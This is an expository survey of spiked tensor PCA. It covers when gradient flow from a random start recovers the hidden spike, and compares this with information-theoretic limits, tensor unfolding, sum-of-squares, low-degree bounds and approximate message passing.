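# Gradient flow from a random start in spiked tensor models: when it finds the hidden vector and when it stalls

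## The model, the algorithm and what counts as recovery

Tensor principal component analysis (tensor PCA) is the task of finding one hidden direction in a large array of numbers that consists mostly of noise. A tensor of order $k$ is an array with $k$ indices, so a matrix is a tensor of order 2 and a cube of numbers is a tensor of order 3. In the standard model, the array is Gaussian noise plus a faint copy of a unit vector, the *spike*, multiplied by itself $k$ times. Montanari and Richard (2014) introduced this spiked tensor model in *A statistical model for tensor PCA* and mentioned topic modelling, video processing and community detection as sources of such arrays. The model has mostly served as a test case, however. It is about the simplest problem in which the data are sufficient to find the answer but every known fast algorithm fails over a wide range of signal strengths.

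Gradient flow, the simplest algorithm for recovering the hidden vector, starts at a random point on the sphere of candidate directions and moves continuously downhill on a loss that measures how badly the candidate fits the data. This works well for a matrix ($k = 2$). For $k \ge 3$ it needs a signal that grows as a power of the dimension, roughly $N^{(k-2)/2}$ for an array of side $N$. When the signal is much weaker than that, theorists expect the flow to stop in a local minimum created by the noise alone.

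### From a matrix to a tensor

In the matrix case the data are an $N \times N$ array

$$Y = \sqrt{N}\,\lambda\, v v^{\top} + W,$$

where $v$ is the spike, the entries of $W$ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\lambda \ge 0$ is the signal-to-noise ratio. The factor $\sqrt{N}$ puts the two terms on the same footing: the largest singular value of $W$ itself grows like $\sqrt{N}$, so the interesting values of $\lambda$ are of order one. The maximum-likelihood estimate of $v$ is the leading eigenvector of $Y$ (strictly, of its symmetric part), which is quick to compute. Jagannath, Lopatto and Miolane (2018), in *Statistical thresholds for Tensor PCA*, recount the classical result. Below a critical $\lambda$ the leading eigenvector is asymptotically perpendicular to $v$, and above it the cosine between them rises continuously from zero. This is the BBP transition, after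 Baik, Ben Arous and Péché.

With three indices the entries become $Y_{ijl} = \sqrt{N}\,\lambda\, v_i v_j v_l + W_{ijl}$, and in general

$$Y = \sqrt{N}\,\lambda\, v^{\otimes k} + W,$$

where $v^{\otimes k}$ is the array whose entry at position $(i_1,\dots,i_k)$ is the product $v_{i_1}\cdots v_{i_k}$.

The spike is very faint in each entry of the array. If $v$ spreads its weight evenly, each of its coordinates has size $N^{-1/2}$, and the spike adds about $\lambda N^{-(k-1)/2}$ to each entry. With $N = 10{,}000$, that is $0.01\lambda$ for a matrix and $0.0001\lambda$ for a tensor of order 3, against noise of size 1. Recovery is possible only because the spike slightly shifts all $10^{12}$ entries of the order-3 tensor in a consistent pattern determined by $v$.

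### The loss, split into signal and noise

Since the noise entries are independent standard Gaussians, the log-likelihood of a candidate unit vector $x$ is, up to a constant,

$$-\tfrac12 \big\| Y - \sqrt{N}\lambda\, x^{\otimes k} \big\|^2 = -\tfrac12\|Y\|^2 + \sqrt{N}\lambda\,\langle Y, x^{\otimes k}\rangle - \tfrac12 N\lambda^2 \|x\|^{2k}.$$

Here $\langle Y, x^{\otimes k}\rangle$ is the sum of the entrywise products of the two arrays. The term $\|Y\|^2$ does not involve $x$, and $\|x\|^{2k} = 1$ on the unit sphere, so maximum likelihood means maximising $\langle Y, x^{\otimes k}\rangle$ over the sphere. This does not require knowing $\lambda$, which only multiplies the objective.

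It is convenient to stretch the sphere to radius $\sqrt{N}$, so that the coordinates of a typical point are of order one, and to flip the sign so that good candidates lie low. This is the convention of Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2018), in *Algorithmic thresholds for tensor PCA*, the paper that supplies the main theorem on gradient flow in this model. Substituting the formula for $Y$ gives

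$$H(x) = -N^{-\frac{k-1}{2}} \langle Y, x^{\otimes k}\rangle = H_0(x) - N\lambda\, m(x)^k, \qquad m(x) = \frac{v\cdot x}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

The number $m$ is the *overlap*, the cosine of the angle between the current point and the spike. All the signal in the loss enters through it. The remainder, $H_0(x) = -N^{-(k-1)/2}\langle W, x^{\otimes k}\rangle$, is a random landscape with mean zero. Because the entries of $W$ are independent with unit variance, the covariance of $\langle W, a\rangle$ and $\langle W, b\rangle$ is just $\langle a, b\rangle$, and because $\langle x^{\otimes k}, y^{\otimes k}\rangle = (x\cdot y)^k$,

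$$\mathbb{E}\,[H_0(x)H_0(y)] = N\left(\frac{x\cdot y}{N}\right)^k.$$

The covariance depends only on the angle between $x$ and $y$, so the noise landscape is isotropic and does not depend on $v$. Heights at perpendicular points are independent, and for $k=3$ the heights at two points 60 degrees apart have correlation $1/8$. Physicists studied $H_0$ as the spherical $p$-spin glass long before anyone added a spike to it. $H_0$ depends only on the symmetric part of $W$, so papers that symmetrise the noise from the outset study the same problem.

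For $k=3$ and $N = 10{,}000$, the noise term has standard deviation $\sqrt{N} = 100$ at any fixed point. The signal term is $-10{,}000\lambda$ at the spike but only $-0.01\lambda$ at a point with overlap 0.01. For $\lambda = 1$, this second value is ten thousand times smaller in magnitude than the standard deviation of the noise. The sphere is also so large that the minimum of the noise term over it is proportional to $N$. This minimum is about $-1.66N$ in the present units, converted from the constant 2.87 that Montanari and Richard tabulate for order 3.

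### Gradient flow and Langevin dynamics

The *gradient* of the loss is the vector of its slopes, and it points in the direction of steepest ascent. On a sphere only the part along the surface counts, so one subtracts the part that points outwards. Writing $DH$ for the ordinary vector of partial derivatives, the spherical gradient and the flow are

$$\nabla H(x) = DH(x) - \frac{x\cdot DH(x)}{N}\,x, \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = -\nabla H(x).$$

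Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?*, who study a model with a noisy matrix alongside the tensor, write the same constraint differently, as

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial x_i} - \mu(t)\,x_i,$$

with a multiplier $\mu(t)$ that keeps the length of $x$ fixed. For the pure tensor the multiplier has a simple meaning. The loss is a homogeneous polynomial of degree $k$, so $x\cdot DH = kH$, and hence $\mu = -kH/N$: up to the factor $-k$, it is the current loss per dimension.

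Computing the gradient means contracting the data tensor with $k-1$ copies of the current point. For $k=3$, one forms the sums $\sum_{j,l} Y_{ijl}x_jx_l$ for every $i$ (and symmetrises if $Y$ is not symmetric). Gradient descent, the version of gradient flow that a computer can run, repeatedly takes a finite step against the gradient and rescales the result to the sphere. As the step size goes to infinity, only the contraction and the rescaling remain, and the algorithm becomes tensor power iteration. Wu and Zhou (2024) describe power iteration this way in *Sharp Analysis of Power Iteration for Tensor PCA*.

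The loss changes at the rate $-\|\nabla H\|^2$ along the flow, so it never rises, and the flow can stop only at a *critical point*, where the gradient is zero. The eigenvalues of the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives, are the curvatures of the landscape at that point in mutually perpendicular directions. If all are positive, the point is a *local minimum*, and the flow returns to it after a small push. If at least one is negative, the point is a *saddle*, and a small push along that direction sends the flow downhill again.

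The Hessian at overlap zero also differs between $k=2$ and $k \ge 3$. For a spiked matrix ($k=2$), the signal term has zero slope there but curves downwards towards the spike, with curvature $-2\lambda$. For $k \ge 3$, both its slope and its curvature are zero. Ben Arous, Mei and colleagues (2017), in *The landscape of the spiked tensor model*, call this a flat region of the expected loss and observe that most of the sphere's volume lies close to it.

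Many of the theorems about gradient flow come from papers on a noisier process, *Langevin dynamics*, which adds random kicks to the descent:

$$dX_t = -\beta\,\nabla H(X_t)\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dB_t,$$

where $B_t$ is Brownian motion on the sphere and $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. At $\beta = 0$ the process is a pure random walk. If one measures time in units of $1/\beta$, the drift becomes ordinary gradient descent and the kicks have variance proportional to $1/\beta$, so gradient flow is the limit $\beta = \infty$, or zero temperature. Ben Arous and colleagues prove their 2018 recovery theorem for finite $\beta$ and for $\beta=\infty$ together. Ben Arous, Gerbelot and Piccolo (2024), in *Langevin dynamics for high-dimensional optimization*, likewise carry their Langevin results over to gradient flow.

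### The random start and the sign problem

With no prior knowledge of $v$, the natural start is a uniformly random point, obtained by drawing $N$ independent Gaussian numbers and rescaling the vector to length $\sqrt{N}$. If we choose perpendicular axes with $v$ along one of them, the squared cosines of the random point with the $N$ axes add up to 1. By symmetry they all have the same average, so the overlap $m$ with the spike satisfies $\mathbb{E}[m^2] = 1/N$ exactly, and its typical size is $N^{-1/2}$. For large $N$, the rescaled overlap $\sqrt{N}\,m$ is close to a standard Gaussian.

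With $N = 10{,}000$, the typical overlap is 0.01, an angle of about 89.4 degrees. About a third of starts have a larger overlap in absolute value, about one in twenty exceed 0.02, and about 8% fall below 0.001. The probability of an overlap above 0.1 is less than one in $10^{23}$, so picking random points until one lies near the spike is hopeless. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) make the general point in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* that the chance of a random guess having an overlap of order one is exponentially small in $N$. The band of the sphere where $m$ is of order $N^{-1/2}$ or less is called the *equator*. It contains nearly all of the surface, and every uninformed run begins in it.

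Half of all random starts have a negative overlap, and what this means depends on the parity of $k$.

For even $k$, $(-v)^{\otimes k} = v^{\otimes k}$, so the data are identical for spikes $v$ and $-v$, and no method can distinguish them. The likelihood has two maximisers, $x$ and $-x$. Recovery therefore means recovery up to sign, and success should be measured by $|m|$. A start with negative overlap does no harm, since the flow then moves toward $-v$. A second run from the opposite point would add nothing, because the landscape is symmetric and the run would mirror the first.

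For odd $k$ the data do determine the sign, so a start with negative overlap is a problem. When $m$ is negative, the signal term $-N\lambda m^k$ is positive, and descending it raises $m$ towards zero, where the signal's pull vanishes. Ben Arous, Gerbelot and Piccolo (2024), in *Permutation recovery of spikes in noisy high-dimensional tensor estimation*, find that overlaps which start negative get trapped at the equator. Running the flow from both $x$ and $-x$ fixes this, because the starting overlaps are $m$ and $-m$, so one run starts on the correct side. The two runs are not mirror images, since for odd $k$ the noise landscape changes sign between opposite points. The run with the lower final loss is the one to keep, at least when $\lambda$ is large, because the loss near the spike is about $-\lambda N$ and no valley of the noise goes that deep.

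Theorems in this area usually handle the sign by assuming a start in the hemisphere $m > 0$. For odd $k$, a success probability tending to one in such a theorem therefore means that a single run without this assumption succeeds about half the time, while at least one of two runs from opposite starting points succeeds with probability close to one.

### Weak recovery, strong recovery and order-one time

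An estimate $\hat{x}$ achieves *weak recovery* if, for some fixed $\eta > 0$, the probability that its overlap $m(\hat{x})$ is at least $\eta$ tends to one as $N$ grows. It achieves *strong recovery* if $m(\hat{x})$ tends to one. For even $k$ one replaces $m$ with $|m|$, and some papers, such as *A Smooth Computational Transition in Tensor PCA* (Li, 2025), use the absolute value throughout. Both definitions concern how the overlap behaves as $N$ grows, so a single value, such as an overlap of 0.05 at $N = 10{,}000$, cannot show whether an estimate achieves either. An overlap that shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$ does not count as recovery.

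*The landscape of the spiked tensor model*, by Ben Arous and colleagues, uses a weaker definition of recovery, which requires only that the *expected* absolute overlap stay above a constant. A method can meet it by finding the spike half the time and failing completely otherwise, as a single gradient-flow run does when $k$ is odd and the signal is ample.

At a fixed signal strength, even the exact maximum-likelihood estimate falls short of strong recovery. Jagannath and colleagues derive a formula for its residual error. For $k=3$, the formula gives a limiting overlap of about 0.95 at $\lambda = 2$ and 0.998 at $\lambda = 10$. In *Algorithmic thresholds for tensor PCA*, Ben Arous and colleagues prove that if $\lambda$ grows with $N$, gradient flow and Langevin dynamics go on to strong recovery once they have reached weak recovery. For the pure tensor with $k\ge3$, gradient flow needs a growing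 $\lambda$ anyway, so the hard part is leaving the equator.

Recovery *in order-one time* means that the overlap is high at all times after some $T_0$ that does not grow with $N$. The scaling of $H$ sets the unit of time. Each component of the noise gradient has variance $k$, so at a random start the point moves at speed about $\sqrt{kN}$ on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{N}$. In one unit of time, the noise alone can therefore move the point a distance comparable to the radius. Order-one time refers to the continuous path and does not determine how many discrete steps a computer needs to follow it. Each step also requires reading all $N^k$ entries of the tensor.

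### Several samples

Suppose that instead of one tensor there are $M$ independent ones, $Y^1,\dots,Y^M$, with the same spike and fresh noise in each. The likelihood depends on them only through their average, in which the signal is unchanged and the noise has variance $1/M$. Multiplying the average by $\sqrt{M}$ restores unit noise and gives

$$\sqrt{M}\,\bar{Y} = \sqrt{N}\,\big(\sqrt{M}\lambda\big)\,v^{\otimes k} + W'.$$

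So $M$ samples at signal strength $\lambda$ are equivalent to one sample at $\sqrt{M}\lambda$. If each sample has $\lambda = 1$, it takes $M = N^{2\alpha}$ samples to match a single tensor with $\lambda = N^{\alpha}$.

The introduction of *Algorithmic thresholds for tensor PCA* prints $M = N^{\alpha/2}$ here, which is a slip, since the rule $\lambda \mapsto \sqrt{M}\lambda$ in the same introduction implies $M = N^{2\alpha}$. For $\alpha = 1/2$ and $N = 10{,}000$, the target is $\lambda = 100$. The correct formula gives 10,000 samples and a signal of $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$, while the printed one gives 10 samples and a signal of about 3. The later papers with Gerbelot and Piccolo agree with the correct formula, as their condition on the number of samples, $M = N^{\alpha'}$ with $\alpha' > k-2$, has exactly twice the exponent of the single-sample condition $\alpha > (k-2)/2$.

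The averaged loss, $H_0/\sqrt{M} - N\lambda m^k$, is the single-sample loss at strength $\sqrt{M}\lambda$ divided by $\sqrt{M}$, so its gradient flow follows the same path $\sqrt{M}$ times more slowly. This is why Ben Arous and colleagues report a running time of order $N^{(k-2)/2}$ in their paper on permutation recovery, which uses the averaged loss unchanged, but a time of order one in their companion paper on Langevin dynamics, which multiplies the loss by $\sqrt{M}$.

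### Converting between normalisations

Signal strengths from different papers are not comparable as printed. Some authors omit the factor $\sqrt{N}$, others shrink the noise, and others give the spike length $\sqrt{N}$ in place of 1. One rule covers every case. Write the data as $a\,v^{\otimes k}$ plus noise, with $v$ a unit vector, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of the noise after contraction with $x^{\otimes k}$ for a fixed unit vector $x$. Then

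$$\lambda = \frac{a}{s\sqrt{N}}.$$

| Source | Data as written there, in common symbols | Equivalent $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Arous and colleagues, *Algorithmic thresholds for tensor PCA*; Jagannath and colleagues | $\sqrt{N}\lambda\, v^{\otimes k} + W$, independent unit-variance noise | $\lambda$ |
| Wu and Zhou | $\lambda_N\, v^{\otimes k} + W$, same noise | $\lambda_N/\sqrt{N}$ |
| Montanari and Richard | $\beta\, v^{\otimes k} + Z$, with $s^2 = k/N$ | $\beta/\sqrt{k}$ |
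| Ben Arous and colleagues, *The landscape of the spiked tensor model* | $\lambda'\, v^{\otimes k} + W/\sqrt{2N}$, with $W$ averaged over permutations of the indices | $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda'$ |
| Li | $\kappa\, x^{\otimes k} + G$, with $x$ of length $\sqrt{N}$ and $s^2 = k!$ | $\kappa N^{(k-1)/2}/\sqrt{k!}$ |
| Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, tensor part | $\sqrt{N(k-1)!}\; v^{\otimes k}$ plus symmetric noise of variance $\Delta_k$ | $1/\sqrt{k\Delta_k}$ |

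The factor $\sqrt{2}$ in the fourth row is easy to check. Two of the papers give a formula for the signal strength at which a local optimum near the spike first appears, and the formulas differ by exactly that factor.

Notation varies between papers. Many write $n$ for $N$ and $p$ for $k$, and Montanari and Richard use $\beta$ for signal strength, not inverse temperature. Li uses $\lambda$ for the constant in $\kappa = \lambda n^{-p/4}$, which differs from the $\lambda$ in the table's last column. The power $n^{-p/4}$ also appears in *The Kikuchi Hierarchy and Tensor PCA* (2019) as the scale that the best known fast algorithms reach. This power shrinks as the dimension grows, but multiplying it by $N^{(k-1)/2}$ gives $N^{(k-2)/4}$, which grows for every $k \ge 3$.

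## The limits to compare with: any method, any fast method, and message passing

Gradient flow needs a signal $\lambda$ of order $N^{(k-2)/2}$. With unlimited computing time, a constant $\lambda$ is enough. The best known polynomial-time methods need about $N^{(k-2)/4}$, the square root of what gradient flow needs. *Approximate message passing* (AMP), the standard algorithm from statistical physics for such problems, seems to do no better than gradient flow when it starts at random.

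### With unlimited computing time

Montanari and Richard bounded the information-theoretic threshold from both sides. They showed that the expected error of every estimator stays above a fixed constant if $\lambda \le 1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$. Their upper bound on the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate becomes informative once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.66 for $k=3$ and 1.79 for $k=4$ (2.87 and 3.59 in their units).

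Jagannath and colleagues closed this gap for a spike drawn uniformly from the sphere. Their result, already in the normalisation used here, rests on the function

$$f_\lambda(t) = \lambda^2 t^k + \log(1-t) + t, \qquad 0 \le t < 1,$$

in which $t$ stands for the squared overlap. The first term grows with the alignment. The other two are negative together and reflect, roughly, how few directions lie that close to the spike. When $\lambda$ is small, $f_\lambda$ is negative everywhere except at $t=0$. The threshold $\lambda_c$ is the largest $\lambda$ for which $f_\lambda$ never rises above zero. Below $\lambda_c$ the overlap of the maximum-likelihood estimate tends to zero. Above it the overlap tends to $\sqrt{q_*}$, where $q_*$ is the point at which $f_\lambda$ is largest, and no other estimator has a larger limiting overlap.

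Solving for the threshold numerically gives $\lambda_c \approx 1.21$ for $k=3$ and $1.41$ for $k=4$. At that point the overlap jumps from 0 to about 0.80 for $k=3$ and about 0.90 for $k=4$. This jump, which has no counterpart in the matrix case, has a simple cause. Fix the overlap at $m$, take the highest likelihood among points with that overlap, and plot it against $m$. A second peak, well away from $m=0$, first appears at

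$$\lambda_s = \sqrt{\frac{(k-1)^{k-1}}{k(k-2)^{k-2}}},$$

which is 1.15 for $k=3$ and 1.30 for $k=4$. Between $\lambda_s$ and $\lambda_c$ this peak is lower than the one at $m=0$, so the global maximum is still a product of the noise. At $\lambda_c$ the peak near the spike overtakes it.

For even $k\ge 6$, Jagannath and colleagues also prove that above $\lambda_c$ some statistical test almost always distinguishes the spiked tensor from pure noise, while below $\lambda_c$ no test has more than a vanishing advantage over guessing.

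Lesieur, Miolane and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical and computational phase transitions in spiked tensor estimation*, found the same thresholds using a Bayesian approach. They write the noise variance as $\Delta$ and draw the spike's entries independently from a known distribution. For standard Gaussian entries, which amount to a uniformly random direction, they report a critical value of $\Delta\, k\log k$ of 0.754 for $k=3$ and 0.701 for $k=4$. Converting with $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{k\Delta}$ gives $\lambda_c = 1.21$ and $1.41$. For large $k$, their formula $\Delta \approx 1/(k \log k)$ means that $\lambda_c$ grows only like $\sqrt{\log k}$. If the entries are known to be $\pm1$, the threshold falls to 1.09 for $k=3$ and 1.15 for $k=4$.

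The best possible estimator and the maximum-likelihood estimator can have different thresholds, and *Statistical Limits in Random Tensors with Multiple Correlated Spikes* (Qi and Decurninge, 2025) defines the two separately. For a single uniform spike, the thresholds are the same. However, at constant $\lambda$ nobody knows how to maximize the likelihood without something like a search over exponentially many candidates.

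### Unfolding the tensor into a matrix

The simplest fast method that beats gradient flow is *tensor unfolding*, which Montanari and Richard proposed. For $k=4$ it goes as follows.

1. Arrange the $N^4$ entries in an $N^2\times N^2$ matrix. The pair $(i_1,i_2)$ labels the row and the pair $(i_3,i_4)$ labels the column.
2. Compute the top singular vector $w$ of this matrix. It has $N^2$ entries.
3. Arrange $w$ in an $N\times N$ matrix and compute the top singular vector of that. This is the estimate of $v$.

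The spike's contribution to the large matrix is $\sqrt{N}\lambda\,uu^\top$, where the unit vector $u$ lists all the products $v_iv_j$. The problem has become that of a rank-one matrix in noise, with $N^2$ in place of $N$, and the BBP transition applies. The largest singular value of the noise is about $2N$, and $w$ starts to align with $u$ once $\sqrt{N}\lambda$ exceeds $N$, that is, once $\lambda > \sqrt{N}$. For any even $k$ the same comparison, $\sqrt{N}\lambda > N^{k/4}$, gives

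$$\lambda > N^{(k-2)/4}.$$

Step 3 makes the estimate much more accurate. Just above the transition, $w$ is mostly noise, but this noise is spread evenly over $N^2$ entries. When the noise is reshaped into an $N\times N$ matrix, its largest singular value is at most about $2/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.02 for $N=10{,}000$, while the part of $w$ that comes from the spike stays the same size as $N$ grows. The top singular vector of the reshaped $w$ therefore has an overlap with $v$ that tends to one. Montanari and Richard prove all this for even $k$ and independent noise entries.

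Their original model has symmetric noise, whose repeated entries break the independence that the classical theorems require. Szwagier, Mai and Goulart (2026) settled that case for even $k$ in *A Random Matrix Analysis of Symmetric Tensor Unfolding*, showing that the transition of step 2 is just as sharp and happens at $\sqrt{(k/2)!/(k-1)!}\;N^{(k-2)/4}$ in Montanari and Richard's units. Dividing by $\sqrt{k}$ converts this to the units used here, which gives $0.29\sqrt{N}$ for $k=4$. If the noise is independent, first averaging $Y$ over all permutations of its indices turns the data into the symmetric model and lowers the constant from 1 to 0.29.

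Tensors of odd order have no square unfolding. For $k=3$ one forms the $N\times N^2$ matrix $M$ with $M_{i,jl}=Y_{ijl}$ and takes the leading eigenvector of $MM^\top$. The noise contributes $N^2$ times the identity matrix to $MM^\top$, which doesn't change the eigenvectors, plus fluctuations whose largest eigenvalue is of order $N^{3/2}$. The spike contributes $\lambda^2N$, which becomes comparable to the fluctuations at $\lambda\sim N^{1/4}$. Montanari and Richard's proof required $\lambda$ to reach $\sqrt{N}$, the scale obtained by comparing the largest singular value of the noise in $M$, about $N$, with the signal's $\sqrt{N}\lambda$, though their simulations pointed to $N^{1/4}$. Hopkins, Shi and Steurer proved the $N^{1/4}$ scale for order 3 in 2015, and Qi and Decurninge credit Ben Arous, Huang and Huang with confirming the exponent $(k-2)/4$ for unfolding in general. For symmetric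 noise and odd $k$, the exact constant is still a conjecture of Szwagier and colleagues, which puts the threshold for $k=3$ at $0.49\,N^{1/4}$ in the present units.

*The Kikuchi Hierarchy and Tensor PCA* helps explain why unfolding needs so much less signal than a method that moves a single point around the sphere. For $k=3$, one can compute the singular vector by an iteration that alternates between a vector with $N$ entries and a vector with $N^2$ entries, which holds a separate estimate for every product $v_iv_j$. Gradient flow has only the $N$ numbers in $x$, so its estimate of $v_iv_j$ has to be $x_ix_j$. The larger state also makes the problem linear. Near the equator, the pull of the spike on gradient flow is proportional to $m^{k-1}$, which is very small for a random start. In the unfolded problem, the pull is proportional to the current alignment itself, as for an ordinary matrix,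 so a small initial alignment grows by a constant factor at each step.

### Sum-of-squares, and why the constant is not sharp

*Sum-of-squares* is a more powerful family of methods that takes much more computation. Maximising $\langle Y, x^{\otimes k}\rangle$ directly is hard because the sphere is not a convex set. Sum-of-squares instead replaces $x$ with a table of numbers that stand for the averages of $x_i$, $x_ix_j$ and so on, up to products of $D$ coordinates. The table need not come from an actual distribution of points, but it must satisfy some of the conditions that true averages over the sphere satisfy, chiefly that the average of a squared polynomial is never negative. The objective is linear in the table, so a semidefinite program can maximise it in time $N^{O(D)}$. Das and Schramm (2026) review these programs in *Averaged Annealed Markov Chains Achieve the Algorithmic Threshold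 for Tensor PCA* and report that, up to logarithmic factors, degree $D$ succeeds once $\lambda$ is of order $(N/D)^{(k-2)/4}$. At constant $D$, this is the scale at which unfolding succeeds.

Because the required signal depends on $D$, a user can make up for a weaker signal with more computing time. *Randomstrasse101* (2025), a collection of open problems, pointed out that if this trade-off holds without the logarithmic factors, polynomial-time algorithms have no sharp threshold, because a larger constant $D$ always lowers the required multiple of $N^{(k-2)/4}$. Kothari and Xu (2025), in *Smooth Trade-off for Tensor PCA via Sharp Bounds for Kikuchi Matrices*, proved this for detecting that a spike is present. For recovery, Li constructed polynomial estimators with nearly the same trade-off when the spike has entries $\pm1$. Lowering the required $\lambda$ greatly increases the running time,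 because $D$ is in its exponent. By the formula, halving the required $\lambda$ means multiplying $D$ by 4 for $k=4$ and by 16 for $k=3$.

The polynomial-time threshold is therefore a scale, and the constants in the previous paragraphs apply only to unfolding. The scale is the same for weak and strong recovery. *The Kikuchi Hierarchy and Tensor PCA* shows that one step of power iteration from a point with overlap $\tau$ leaves an error of at most a constant times $1/(\lambda\tau^{k-1})$, so when $\lambda$ grows with $N$, one step makes any fixed overlap nearly perfect.

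### The evidence that no fast method does better

No one can currently prove unconditionally that every polynomial-time algorithm fails on a random problem like this one. The maximisation is NP-hard in the worst case, but Das and Schramm remark that this has little bearing on tensors made of a spike and Gaussian noise. The evidence for $N^{(k-2)/4}$ as the limit for polynomial-time algorithms comes from the failures of particular classes of algorithms and from links to other problems that look hard.

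The most detailed results concern *low-degree polynomials*, estimators that are polynomials of degree at most $D$ in the entries of $Y$. In many such problems, degree of order $\log N$ is enough to match the best known polynomial-time algorithms, so theorists take the failure of much higher degrees as a sign that the problem is computationally hard. For a spike drawn uniformly from the sphere and odd $k$, Kunisky, Moore and Wein showed in 2024 that no polynomial of degree up to order $\sqrt{N}$ achieves weak recovery when $\lambda$ is below a small constant times $(N/D)^{(k-2)/4}$. Fu and Sohn (2026), in *Low-degree estimation thresholds in planted hypergraphs and tensor PCA*, extended the bound to spikes with independent entries from almost any fixed mean-zero distribution, but for a smaller range of degrees. These lower bounds match the algorithms above in their dependence on $N$ and $D$,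 so they are unlikely to be artefacts of a weak proof.

Tsirkas, Wang and Zadik (2026), in *The monotonicity of the Franz-Parisi potential is equivalent with Low-degree MMSE lower bounds*, reached a similar bound for Gaussian spikes by a different method. The Franz–Parisi potential is a free energy that physicists compute as a function of the overlap to see whether a barrier separates uninformative points from good ones. For a broad class of models with Gaussian noise, the paper proves that low-degree estimators fail exactly when an averaged version of this potential is monotone. Its bound for tensor PCA covers every order $k$ but is weaker than Fu and Sohn's by a factor of about $\sqrt{D}$ in $\lambda$.

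All such results are weakest in the step from degree to running time. The usual rule is that degree $D$ corresponds to time $N^{O(D)}$, up to logarithms in the exponent. Fu and Sohn acknowledge that this rule is false in full generality and that finding the right version is an open problem. They still regard the bounds as strong evidence because the predictions have agreed with the conjectured thresholds in the natural models.

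Sum-of-squares programs fail in the same region. According to Das and Schramm, they fail even at degree $N^{c\varepsilon}$, for some constant $c>0$, when $\lambda \le N^{(k-2)/4-\varepsilon}$. They also cite two papers on *statistical-query* algorithms, which receive only approximate averages of functions over the samples. Such algorithms also fail below the polynomial-time threshold in the version of the problem with many independent tensors.

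Reductions cover every polynomial-time algorithm at once but depend on an unproved assumption about another problem. *Average-Case Reductions for k-XOR and Tensor PCA* (Bresler and Harbuzova, 2026) starts from noisy *$k$-XOR*, the problem of recovering a vector of signs from $m$ equations. Each equation gives the product of $k$ randomly chosen coordinates, with a bias $\delta$ towards the correct sign. Known fast algorithms need $m\delta^2$ to be of order $N^{k/2}$. The reduction multiplies pairs of equations that share coordinates. For example, multiplying $x_1x_2x_3$ by $x_3x_4x_5$ gives $x_1x_2x_4x_5$, because $x_3^2=1$, and the new equation has bias $\delta^2$. Repeating this many times turns a moderate number of fairly reliable equations into a huge number of very unreliable ones, which together are nearly a spiked tensor. The main difficulty is choosing the pairs so that the new equations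 look independent.

A fast algorithm for order-$k$ tensor PCA at $\lambda = N^{(k-2)/4-\eta}$, for some fixed $\eta>0$, would yield a fast algorithm for $k'$-XOR, for some $k'>k$, below its own conjectured threshold. This would refute a much older conjecture about random equations, at least in the noisy regimes from which the reductions start. Bresler and Harbuzova also show how to lower the order of the tensor, for example from 7 to 4.

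### Approximate message passing

AMP resembles power iteration, but it subtracts a correction at every step. Let $\hat{Y}$ be the data tensor averaged over permutations of its indices and multiplied by $\sqrt{k/N}$, and let $\hat{Y}\{x\}$ be the vector obtained by contracting it with $k-1$ copies of $x$. With $f(u)=u/\|u\|$, Montanari and Richard's iteration is

$$u^{t+1} = \hat{Y}\{f(u^t)\} - b_t\, f(u^{t-1}), \qquad b_t = (k-1)\,\langle f(u^t), f(u^{t-1})\rangle^{k-2}.$$

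The subtracted term is there because $u^t$ already depends on the noise in $\hat{Y}$. Contracting the same tensor with it again would feed part of that noise back in a correlated form. The correction approximately cancels this effect, and each new iterate then behaves as if it had met fresh noise: it equals $\sqrt{k}\,\lambda\, m_t^{k-1}v$ plus a random vector of length about 1, where $m_t$ is the overlap of $u^t$. The squared overlap $q_t=m_t^2$ consequently follows a recursion in one variable, the *state evolution*:

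$$q_{t+1} = \frac{k\lambda^2 q_t^{\,k-1}}{1+k\lambda^2 q_t^{\,k-1}}.$$

Lesieur and colleagues obtain the same recursion for the Bayesian version of AMP with Gaussian entries of mean zero. Neither paper contains a full proof of it for tensors. Montanari and Richard defer theirs to a later publication, and Lesieur and colleagues rely on standard arguments from statistical physics and on simulations at $N=1000$ that agree with the predicted fixed points.

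Near zero, the recursion is $q_{t+1}\approx k\lambda^2 q_t^{\,k-1}$. For a matrix ($k=2$), each step multiplies the overlap by about $2\lambda^2$, so a small overlap grows when $\lambda>1/\sqrt2$, which is the BBP point for the symmetrised matrix. For $k\ge3$, the exponent of $q_t$ is at least two, so for any constant $\lambda$ a sufficiently small overlap shrinks at every step and zero is a stable fixed point.

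The other fixed points solve $k\lambda^2q^{k-2}(1-q)=1$. They exist only for $\lambda \ge \lambda_s$, where $\lambda_s$ is also the value at which the second likelihood peak appears. Above $\lambda_s$ there are two, and a start must exceed the smaller one to reach the larger. For $k=3$ and $\lambda=2$, they correspond to overlaps of 0.30 and 0.95. With the same information in the tensor, a start at 0.35 goes through 0.39, 0.47, 0.60 and 0.78 on its way to 0.95, while a start at 0.25 drops to 0.21, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.02.

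For large $\lambda$ the overlap to beat is approximately $(\sqrt{k}\,\lambda)^{-1/(k-2)}$. A random start has an overlap of about $N^{-1/2}$, and setting the two equal gives

$$\sqrt{k}\,\lambda \sim N^{(k-2)/2}.$$

For $N=10{,}000$ and $k=3$, this gives $\lambda\approx 58$. We can check the scaling at the first step, where the starting point really is independent of the noise. The spike adds $\sqrt{k}\,\lambda m_0^{k-1}$ to the new overlap, and the noise adds a random term of order $N^{-1/2}$. Since $m_0\sim N^{-1/2}$, the spike's term matches the noise only when $\lambda$ reaches order $N^{(k-2)/2}$.

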